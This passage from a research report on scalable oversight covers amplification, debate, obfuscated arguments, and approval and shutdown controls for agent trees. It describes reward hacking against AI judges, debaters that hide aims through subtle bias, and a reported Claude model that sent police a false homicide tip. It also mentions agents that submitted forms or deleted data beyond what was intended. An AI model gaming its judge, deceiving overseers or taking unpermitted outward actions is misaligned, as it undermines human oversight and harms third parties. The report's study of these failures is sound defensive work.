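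Before the experiment, one defender of factored cognition predicted that ten-minute turns would make a hard Project Euler problem take more than 50 times as long. Both sides expected Relay to struggle, so its failure gives little reason to favor either side.

The defenders mainly reply that their proposals involve trees far larger than any group of people. These trees are imaginary, and a trained model would only approximate them. If every person in a tree asks two subquestions, and the splitting continues to depth 99, the tree has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 nodes, or about 10³⁰. A tree that large could try enormous numbers of ways to divide a problem and discard the bad ones, while 22 volunteers have to use the first idea that looks reasonable. Copies of one model might also cooperate better than employees who compete for credit. Once someone has worked out a good procedure, every copy can follow it, whereas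 each new employee has to learn it.

The last two points apply to trees of any size, so researchers could test them on small ones. The appeal to size is harder to assess. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies generally get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any failing method by supposing it starts to work at some enormous scale. A large tree also gives errors more chances to spread. If agents pass upward whatever they find most convincing, a false but persuasive argument from deep in the tree may reach the root, even if every agent is honest.

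The small experiments can neither support nor refute a claim about 10³⁰ agents. They are more relevant to trees of the size people use now. The bus report has 13 nodes, so the council doesn't benefit even if an astronomically large tree would divide the question better.

A group's size also does not guarantee that anyone can check its work. In principle, a large enough group could run any computer program by having each person act as one transistor, turning simple signals into other simple signals. Nobody in the group would know what the program was doing. Anyone could check one person's work perfectly, but they would learn nothing about whether the program's answer was right.

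## Can people supervise work they cannot judge whole by checking its parts?

The example of the human transistors shows that checking a part does not always help people judge the whole. Anyone who wants people to supervise AI by checking parts has to explain which parts they should check and why the whole answer should be sound if its parts are. The best-known proposals date from 2018 and are training methods in which people's decisions about small pieces of work teach a model to do the large task.

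### Training a model on divided work

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*. It starts with a person, H, and an untrained model, X, and repeats these steps:

1. H receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H can then ask more, using what the earlier answers revealed.
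3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. X learns to predict H's answer from the question alone.
5. The improved X becomes the helper for the next round.

At first X's answers are useless, so H can answer only questions a person could answer alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then leave the simple parts to X and answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer. To save human effort, another model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it produces the answers that X trains on.

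H splits each question only once, but the splits compound over the rounds. If H asks three subquestions each time, then after ten rounds X approximates a tree with 3¹⁰, or 59,049, leaves, without anyone having to build the tree.

Christiano and colleagues give an example similar to the bus report, in which H compares two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask about usefulness, risks and cost, and split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. Merging the answers takes value judgments, such as how to weigh costs now against costs later. X has to learn these judgments from how H merges the answers, since nobody writes them down as a goal for X.

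*Recursive reward modeling*, which Jan Leike and others proposed in the same year, uses the helpers to evaluate work. A *reward model* learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate new work, and developers then train an agent to score well on it. When the work becomes too hard to rate unaided, people rate it with help from agents trained in the same way on easier tasks. An officer comparing two drafts of the bus report might have one helper check sources and another recalculate totals. Recursive reward modeling differs from amplification much as Ought's factored evaluation differs from its factored generation.

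For either method to work on a task too large for a person to judge, four premises have to hold at least roughly:

- **Division:** the answers to the subtasks contain what someone needs to do or judge the whole.
- **Little context:** someone can judge each part correctly without seeing much of the rest.
- **No accumulation:** small errors in the parts do not build up into a large one at the root.
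- **Sound merge:** correct parts lead to a correct whole.

Christiano and colleagues state a more modest key assumption, that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy. The team can be inefficient and only slightly better, because small gains accumulate over repeated rounds of training. But every round has to produce a gain, so if the copies stop being useful at some level of difficulty, X stops improving there.

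### Toy problems in 2018

The first experiment tested the training method on five small puzzles known to divide well. The researchers wrote an algorithm to divide the puzzles in place of a person.

In one puzzle, X was given a rule that sent each of up to 64 items to another item, and had to find where an item would end up after as many as 63 applications of the rule. To find the result of 20 applications, the algorithm used X to find the result of ten, then used X again to apply the rule ten more times to that result. X therefore had to learn two and three applications first, then four to seven, and so on through five levels.

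X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm that split up the questions. If this holds for harder work, people could teach a model to do tasks by showing it how to divide them, which would take far less effort than supplying the answers.

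Accuracy fell slightly with depth because each answer needed several correct answers from the level below. Suppose each answer depends on two from the level below, and X copies a correct answer wrongly one time in a thousand. If mistakes are independent and any mistake ruins the result, accuracy at level d is 0.999 raised to the power 2ᵈ − 1, which is about 97% at level five and 36% at level ten.

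Christiano and colleagues state that the experiment provides no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real tasks. The puzzles were also easier than real work because the algorithm always received the correct answer when it asked a basic question, such as where the rule sends a single item. An agent that looks up the price of a bus may get a wrong answer.

### Summaries of whole books

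In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a harder task with real human judgments, training GPT-3, now a very old model, to summarize books, mostly novels. A program made the task tree by cutting each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained, usually after three rounds of merging. For each task, it also received earlier summaries from the same level as context.

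Labelers gave feedback on single nodes, either by writing a summary or by choosing the better of two, and they worked only from the text the model had received. Above the leaves, that text consisted of the model's own summaries, so a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake could get a good rating. But this was much faster than working on whole books. A labeler needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as a single node took.

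For the final test, labelers did read the books, 40 popular titles from 2020 that the model had not seen in training. They gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7 and more than 15% a 5. Some human-written summaries got the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average. The full-book summaries also got lower ratings than any of the individual tasks, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating at each level.

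The model made some mistakes because it lacked context. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Other mistakes became visible only after the summaries of the parts were merged. Labelers rated a summary of the novel *In an Instant* 2 out of 7. In that summary, a crash kills a character called Mo, who later turns up at a wedding. In the book, Mo's best friend dies instead.

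A summary can also fail even when no leaf summary contains a false statement. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned the presidency. In a novel, love or resentment may build through details each too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme disappears before the final merge. Diffuse evidence caused the same difficulty in Ought's film reviews.

More feedback near the root did not solve the problem. Models trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the merge above them did about as well as models trained on the whole tree. This may be because labelers agreed less about which summary was better when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. If so, human feedback is least reliable at the nodes that matter most. But Wu and colleagues couldn't explain why the last model trained on full trees got worse, and did not rule out a bug.

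They suggest letting labelers consult the original book, with the lower summaries as a guide. The tree made this kind of checking easier, since someone who doubted an isolated fact could trace it to the passage it came from.

### Do the premises hold for agents?

Some tasks are easier to divide than others. Teams of agents did well on financial questions with separate parts and badly in a crafting game where each move depended on the last. A single task can contain both kinds of work. The bus report has separate parts, but whether the city should buy electric buses depends on how the council weighs the parts.

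The evidence is worse for the premise that people can judge parts with little context. When judges in Ought's experiment accepted a false claim, important evidence was nearly always missing. Splitting a hard question also doesn't guarantee easy ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that a research question may lead to subquestions on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Dividing the work is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but according to the paper, how far that is true of alignment research is an open question.

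People may also carry out a good check badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore bases its guarantees on both how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake carrying it out. For example, if a check exposes 90% of false claims when done properly, people do it properly 80% of the time, and a botched check exposes nothing, the check will expose 72% of false claims overall.

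Errors can accumulate. Coding agents failed more often when they built on faulty earlier work. In traced failures, the mistake usually occurred early, and the agents did not use most of the evidence of it. Amplification also risks correlated errors, because copies of one model answer all the subquestions.

There has been less direct study of whether merges are sound. The book summaries show that merges can fail by leaving out what matters. Merges can also fail when the subclaims are true but do not establish the main claim, an error that Ought's judges missed. Handoffs that turned a firm condition into a caveat had a similar effect.

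### An argument with a flaw nobody can find

All these failures can happen when every agent is trying to give the right answer. Another problem, first found in research on *debate*, arises when one of them argues for a wrong answer. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person decides between them. In the recursive form, one debater splits its argument into subclaims, the other challenges one of them, and the debate continues down that branch until the disagreement is simple enough for the person to settle. The person has to follow only one path through the tree of subclaims, as in one version of Ought's experiments. But this works only if the honest debater knows which subclaim to challenge.

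In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests with human debaters, mostly on physics questions. They found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to prevent them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater that did not know which branch the debate had followed.

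They found no fix for *obfuscated arguments*. In these, both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that a few of the many steps must be wrong, but neither knows which. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being flawed. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge can't tell the flawed argument from the correct one.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick mathematical test proves that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater could argue that it has none by claiming that there is no factor below some number and none above it. At least one of these two claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor RSA-2048, a problem so hard that encryption depends on it. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this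 argument would fool a judge, because it looks so different from the honest one. The false physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

They also give a recipe for such arguments. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, and repeats the procedure for the subclaim. After enough repetitions, the argument probably rests on several false assumptions, although each one looks reasonable.

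A judge who checks a few random steps of a long argument learns little about whether it is sound if a single flaw can invalidate it. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one flaw. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw if there is one. If all ten steps are fine, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to 50.3%. To raise it to 95%, the judge would have to check about 950 steps and find no flaw.

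Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold unless many steps are wrong. They expect the same limit to apply to amplification, in which a human splits a question into subquestions for an AI model to answer, because the human might unknowingly choose subquestions that the model can't answer.

### Making the arguer find the flaw

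*Prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changes which debater has to locate the flaw:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

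The prover scores if it correctly predicted whether the estimator's probability for a claim was too high or too low. At each level, the standard is the probability implied by the estimator's new probabilities for the subclaims. At the end, it is the person's judgment.

Suppose the prover defends a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't predict which estimates are too high and which are too low, so it can't expect to gain much, and the estimator wins without finding the false subclaim.

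But an estimator could give the same ten probabilities for a sound argument. It would then reject a true conclusion even though it was only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, and the honest prover would gain little by pointing out such small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be *stable*. This means that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed and preferably small number. When the main claim requires all ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10.

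Arguments based on many separate pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose the bus report claims that most of 99 cities saved money by switching to electric buses. If 66 did, 17 of those findings would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 did, one wrong finding would overturn it, and ρ is 50.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a prover that knows the right answers and has a stable argument can succeed against any estimator. If the prover's answer is wrong, an estimator can keep its average score low with comparable effort, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol therefore protects people from obfuscated arguments by rejecting arguments that are too fragile, including correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which often depend on every step. A July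 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

The estimator's effort also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so the proof is useful only for narrow splits. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover states which subclaims are true. The opponent can win at once by showing that ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter most to the result, and the debate continues there. If the main claim is false, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another false claim. After d levels, the chance that a person catches the prover in a false claim is at least

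1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and two levels, the chance of catching the prover in a single debate is one in 16, so 47 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. With five levels, that takes about 3,070 debates. This guarantee holds for each question, not only on average like the earlier one. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

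Suppose each merge in the bus report is right only if all three of its parts are right. Then ρ is 3, and with two levels, ρ² is 9, which is the number of leaves. An officer would save no work by sampling at random instead of reading all nine. Sampling starts to save work when a conclusion has enough independent support that it could still be right despite several mistakes.

These are theorems about idealized debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to turn their protocol into a practical training experiment, and how many real questions have stable arguments. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how few human judgments debate needs when debaters have unlimited computing power. It lists tests with real language models as an open problem.

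### Experiments with debate and critique

Experiments have tested simpler kinds of debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer without dividing it into a tree. The results show whether an opposing debater helps a weaker judge, but recursive oversight requires more than that.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on scientific and technological topics that most of them did not know. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange and chose again. When the exchange was a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser defended one of the statements, whether it was true or false, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

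This is evidence that hearing both sides helps people, but they still chose wrongly after 42% of the debates, and guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. When the researchers asked about a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically clear.

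*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate during training. A model learned to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker AI judge assigned its reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a problem called *reward hacking*. When the same model also learned to play a critic that argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

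The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues corrected this with a limit of up to 150 words, but the limit also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated objections.

Kenton and colleagues also cite a study by Elasky and others in which debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the gap between them can't be too wide. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) comes closer to dividing the work, because its models work together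 to reduce a disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can check.

### Judging steps or judging results

*Outcome supervision* trains a model on whether its final result is right, while *process supervision* trains it on whether each step is right. The mathematics experiment used outcome supervision, because the judge only had to decide whether the final answer was correct. The book experiment was closer to process supervision, because labelers judged individual nodes and the reward for one node never passed to another.

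Someone who judges only the outcome can reward a right answer reached by bad reasoning, as when a model correctly named the winner of a Go position but gave an invalid proof. They can also miss harm done along the way, as happened when an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment and still passed its tests. Sometimes the outcome comes too late to be judged, since the council will not know for fifteen years whether a fifteen-year cost comparison was right.

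Process supervision avoids the wait, but it depends on someone recognising bad steps, and the evidence on agents suggests that many of them look reasonable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for models that score individual steps comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a step often has a checkable answer. Open-ended work often has no labels showing which steps are correct, and the paper considers it too early to rank step-by-step scoring against debate or recursive reward modeling for agents in real use.

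Iterated amplification supervises a process during training, but the model X learns to give H's answer directly and may solve the problem in a completely different way. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage because treating a problem as a whole is often more efficient than solving its parts. But it also leaves an overseer with less to check. A council that used the finished model would receive a report without a tree of subtasks behind it, and would have to trust that the checks made in training carried over to a new question.

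### Mistakes and deception

The failure studies cover agents that went wrong in ordinary work. They record invented evidence but can't show whether an agent meant to mislead anyone. Their error rates are a poor guide to deliberate deception, because an honest mistake does not depend on where people look. If an officer reads two of the nine leaves in the bus report, a mistake in a random leaf has a 22% chance of being in one of them. An agent that knew which two the officer would read could put a false claim in one of the other seven. Choosing the leaves at random after the agents have finished restores the 22% chance that the officer reads the false claim. The protocol of Li and colleagues similarly makes the prover commit to its answers before the random pick.

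Amplification offers less protection, since its helpers are all copies of the model being trained. Christiano and colleagues argue that these copies should be easier to coordinate than employees, because training gives them no purpose except to answer the question. But if training produced a model with some other aim, every copy would share it.

Kenton and colleagues tested a mild form of this problem by instructing the model, before training began, to behave badly. Training still improved the model's accuracy, and improved it more when a critic was used. This is encouraging, but every problem had a known answer, and an instruction in a prompt may be easier to override than an aim a model acquired in training.

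A system can pursue a hidden aim without saying anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually choose among many true arguments for a correct conclusion. In their mathematical model, a debater shifts its probability estimates by amounts too small to make it lose the debate, which passes on information the judge never asked for. The amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

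An agent that favored one bus manufacturer could do something similar by taking every example from that company's satisfied customers. Each example would be accurate, and the conclusion that electric buses save money might be correct too. Holland and colleagues propose a check for small biases that persist over many rounds. This check gives a debater less room to pursue a hidden aim, but it also gives the judge more work.

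## Where does limited human attention do the most good?

Extra checks help only if someone has time to do them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an organisation's capacity to review work doesn't grow when its agents produce more of it. An officer with an hour for the bus report can read the plans, a few leaves or the final draft, but not everything.

A simple rule helps to compare these options. A minute of review is worth roughly

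q · L · d · (1 − m) / c,

where

- q is the chance that the step contains a mistake,
- L is the loss if the mistake stays,
- d is the chance that the person catches it,
- m is the chance that an automatic check would catch it anyway, and
- c is the number of minutes the review takes.

Strictly, d should count only mistakes that the automatic check missed, because these may be harder to see. In the coding experiment, people fixed 39% of the silent defects, and this figure meets that condition because all of the silent defects had passed the supplied checks.

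### An hour on the bus report

The 13 nodes involve 17 steps of work: four plans, nine leaves and four merges. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose each step goes wrong 3% of the time, and the officer catches 50% of planning mistakes and 40% of the others. Automatic checks catch 50% of leaf mistakes and 20% of merge mistakes, but no planning mistakes, because they only compare each result with its handoff. A plan takes five minutes to review, a merge eight and a leaf ten.

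The loss L depends on what the council cares about. If it cares only whether the final report is right, any mistake spoils the report, so L is 1 everywhere. If the council instead expects to find every mistake eventually and have the work redone, L is the number of later steps that agents must repeat, which is 16 for a mistake in the root plan and 2 for a mistake in a leaf.

| Step reviewed | Later steps to repeat | Mistakes removed per 1,000 minutes | Repeated steps avoided per 1,000 minutes |
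|---|---|---|---|
| Root plan | 16 | 3.0 | 48 |
| Chapter plan | 5 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Leaf | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Chapter merge | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Root merge | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Root plan, mistakes hard to see | 16 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Chapter plan, mistakes hard to see | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

For example, the third column for a leaf is 0.03 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.0006 per minute, or 0.6 per 1,000 minutes.

When planning mistakes are visible, plan review takes less time and removes more mistakes than leaf review. Reading all four plans and all four merges takes 52 minutes and removes about one mistake per ten reports. Reading six leaves takes an hour and removes about one mistake per 28 reports.

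In the last two rows, the officer catches only 5% of planning mistakes. This could happen if the council wants figures for next year's budget but the officer doesn't know that, so a plan to compare costs over fifteen years looks sensible. If only the final result matters, reading plans is now the worst use of the hour. If rework matters, the root plan is still worth reading because so much depends on it. Checking the leaves becomes a better use of time only if the officer would catch fewer than one planning mistake in 80. If nobody can spot a plan's faults by reading it, it may be better to run one leaf first and check the result.

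The rule doesn't account for mistakes that reviewers introduce. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, includes reviewers' errors in its measure of loss and proposes recording how often reviewers change correct results. These errors matter most when the work under review contains few mistakes. If the officer wrongly changed one correct leaf in a hundred, each leaf review would add 0.0097 mistakes on average and remove 0.006, making the report worse.

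Both d and c can change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Putting last year's accounts next to the maintenance estimate could therefore make the review shorter and more careful.

### Comparing the attachment points

| Attachment point | Mistakes it reaches | Mistakes it misses | Cost in attention | Strength of evidence |
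|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task statement | Vague aims, missing limits | Anything agents get wrong later | Minutes, once | Weak: an AI annotator judged that a fixed task contract could have reached two thirds of 95 failures |
| Plan | Wrong or missing subtasks, false assumptions | Sound-looking plans that agents can't carry out or don't follow | Low for one plan, higher if the tree keeps growing | Mixed: traces show early mistakes, but good plans left weak agents failing most web tasks |
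| Handoffs | Altered questions, lost conditions, unsourced facts, excess permissions | Bad decisions based on correct messages | High for a person, low for a program | Moderate for the problem, weak for human review as the remedy |
| Leaf actions | Harmful acts, before they happen | Wrong conclusions from permitted acts | Very high for all actions, low for outward ones | Real incidents and software tests, but little on how well people judge requests |
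| Merges | Contradictions, conclusions that don't follow | Evidence missing from every input | Moderate | Weak: one small experiment with people, plus the book summaries |
| Final result | Visible errors, a mismatch with what the council wanted | Silent misses, side effects | One long review | Strongest: controlled experiments, in which people missed many mistakes |
| Power to stop | Continuing harm, runaway growth | Anything already irreversible | Low, if something raises an alarm | Software tests, but little on when people use it |

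The best evidence is about reviewing the final result, and it mostly shows that people overlook mistakes there. The case for reviewing earlier rests more on traces and arithmetic than on trials with human reviewers. This is a reason to favour measures that take a person little time or let a program do most of the checking.

### Fixing the criteria before work starts

Acceptance criteria are the conditions a result must meet before anyone accepts it. The council might require that the cost comparison cover five years, that every price date from 2025 or later, and that the report list any figure the agents couldn't find. It helps to write the criteria before the work starts, because people tend to go along with an answer they have already seen, and an agent that sets its own standard afterwards can choose one its work already meets.

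*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates what an evaluator measures from which measurements count as success. In one example, an agent must decide from a patient's record whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The evaluator can record the verdict, the evidence the agent cited and the period it examined. The hospital decides in advance whether a correct verdict still counts if the agent looked at the wrong period.

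Changing the criteria late can force agents to repeat work. As Chatrath and colleagues note, an evaluator can score old work against a new criterion only if the logs contain the information needed to apply it. If the council later decides that all prices must come from the same year, but the agents never recorded the years, the agents will have to do the work again.

In the bus example, suppose that spending fifteen minutes on criteria lets automatic checks catch 70% of leaf mistakes instead of 50%. This removes 9 × 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.054 mistakes per report, or 3.6 per 1,000 minutes, slightly more than plan review removes. The council can also reuse the criteria for its next report.

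Criteria can cover only what someone thought to include. Agents can help draft them, but an agent that misread the question may write criteria that suit its misreading. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that programs can apply a standard, but the authority to set or revise it has to remain with a person or an institution. For the bus report, someone who knows why the council asked for it should approve the criteria.

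### A source for every fact

A second measure is to reject any handoff that contains a fact without a source. Under this rule, the root agent's wrong figure of 40 buses would reach the cost branch with an empty source field, and a program could send the handoff back before the branch used the figure in a calculation.

Citing a source helps only if a checker looks it up. Li and colleagues explain that a reference to a paper can look exactly the same whether or not the paper exists. A checker that reads only the citing text can't tell the difference, and adding more such checkers doesn't help. They report that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that did not exist. They also describe a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The error became public only after a university researcher alerted the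 media.

The maintenance agent could therefore pass on its figure with a link, the sentence that contains the figure, and the year. A program can check that the page exists, that the sentence appears on it, and that the agent opened it. A person still has to judge whether a figure from another city applies here. For a calculated number, the source is the calculation and its inputs, and each input needs its own source.

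The officer can check a sample by hand. If 10% of the sources are bad, five random checks will find at least one bad source 41% of the time, and twenty will find one 88% of the time.

This measure would do little about bad decisions, which started more of the 95 traced failures than made-up facts did.

### Approval before outward or irreversible actions

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about a murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model's job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description", although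 the site contained no description.

According to Anthropic's account, quoted by Bot Mutiny, the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions." The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it for investigation. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than two months later, and they called the delay unacceptable.

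Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this case and others like it had minimal real-world impact. But a list of forbidden actions fails to block any action its author left out. With an approval gate, nothing leaves the system unless it is on a list of permitted actions or a person has approved it. Someone who reviewed the tip before it was sent would probably have realised that the language model had not seen anybody.

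The gate also has to work whether or not the model complies. Fortune mentions a separate incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping beforehand.

Approval is worth most when requests are rare and quick to judge. Suppose 5% of the messages agents want to send in the council's name are improper, and the officer spends a minute on each message and catches 70% of the improper ones. Approval then stops 35 improper messages per 1,000 minutes. If sending one is as bad as spoiling the report, that is over ten times the value of plan review. If the officer must also approve every web search, and only one request in 1,000 is improper, approval stops only 0.7 improper requests in the same time. Approval fatigue would probably lower that number further.

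A program can also pick out the actions that deserve attention. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a way to limit the total risk from approved actions. Agents can create as many helpers as they like inside a sandbox, and each helper draws on a shared risk budget only when it gains the right to act outside. The council might accept a 1% chance that at least one message sent in its name causes serious harm. If each message carries a risk of at most 0.1%, the council can approve ten, because the chance of at least one harm is never more than the sum of the separate chances. Counting 0.1% for each of the 13 agents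 when they start would exceed the budget before any of them had sent a message.

The guarantee holds only if the risk estimates are right for the requests that reach the gate. If half the requests are harmless and half carry a 0.2% risk, the average risk is 0.1%. But if agents forward only the risky half, each approval carries a 0.2% risk, twice what the budget records. Wang supports the proposal with proofs and simulations, but nobody has yet shown how to get reliable estimates for real agents.

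Existing software may also fail to stop all actions while an approval is pending. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, five of which can ask for approval before an action. In all five, the request paused only the branch that made it, so an agent working in parallel could still act. This rarely mattered in ordinary test tasks, where models usually made changes one at a time, but it is more of a concern in a task tree, which is built to run branches in parallel. Khan fixed the problem with a separate program that every outward action must pass through.

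### Stopping a whole tree

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the agents it started. If the officer stops only the planner of the cost branch, its three leaf agents may keep searching, and perhaps keep writing to people, even though the planner can no longer receive their results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends recursive shutdown, automatic expiry for agents whose parent agent is no longer running, and caps on how many subagents run at once.

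Recursive shutdown passes the order down the tree. Each agent that receives it could do the following:

1. Stop starting new agents.
2. Pass the order to every agent it has already started.
3. Cancel waiting actions and give up its permissions.
4. Report what it finished, what it cancelled and what it is unsure about.

If an agent passed the order on before it stopped delegating, it could start a new child that never received the order.

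*L3M* (2026) describes a system that limits how agents delegate. An agent may be barred from starting others, allowed to start only temporary ones, or allowed to start ones that persist. Temporary agents end when the call that started them returns. The system refuses any request to give an agent wider permissions than its parent has. Each agent's name begins with its parent's name, so a parent can find all its descendants with one search.

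Expiry times still work if the stop order gets lost. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which every permission has an end time, which an agent that passes the permission on can shorten but never extend. Long jobs need regular renewals. If the cost branch has to renew its permissions every ten minutes, an agent there that nobody can reach loses them within ten minutes. A short interval limits the damage but can interrupt useful work if a renewal arrives late.

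Caps on nesting, simultaneous agents and running time help keep a tree of agents small enough to stop. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, allows three levels of nesting and five simultaneous subagents by default. But a cap on simultaneous agents doesn't limit the total. If each subagent finished in two minutes, five at a time could still complete 150 subtasks in an hour. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025), which describes a tree of agents that analyse device software, therefore also limits each agent's steps or time. An agent stops when it completes its task, reaches its limit or fails in a way it can't recover from.

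After pressing stop, the officer should still check what the agents did. Khan found that some actions took effect after the software had reported a run as cancelled or timed out. Stopping a run also cannot recall a letter that an agent has already sent.

### When should an agent ask for review?

Instead of choosing steps by their position in the tree, a system can send a person the work most likely to be wrong. In the review-value rule, this raises q. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) analyses a cheap screening model that passes doubtful work to a more expensive one, and the same arithmetic applies when the reviewer is a person. If a share π of the work is wrong, and the screen flags a share r of the wrong work and f of the correct work, the reviewer sees

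πr + (1 − π)f

of the total. With π = 3%, r = 80% and f = 10%, that is about 12%. One flagged piece in five contains a mistake, compared with one in 33 overall, so a minute of review is worth between six and seven times as much. The drawback is that a fifth of the mistakes go through without anyone looking at them.

Chatrath and colleagues calculated how much review a reliability target would require. They gave 750 clinical audit cases to 16 agent systems, each of which stated its confidence in its answer. Answers below a threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Reliability is then

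(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review).

This explains why two systems with nearly the same accuracy needed different amounts of review to reach 76%. Claude Sonnet 5's accepted answers were right about 84% of the time and GPT-5.4's about 78%, because Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how clearly confidence separated the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no threshold met the requirement except one that sent every answer to review.

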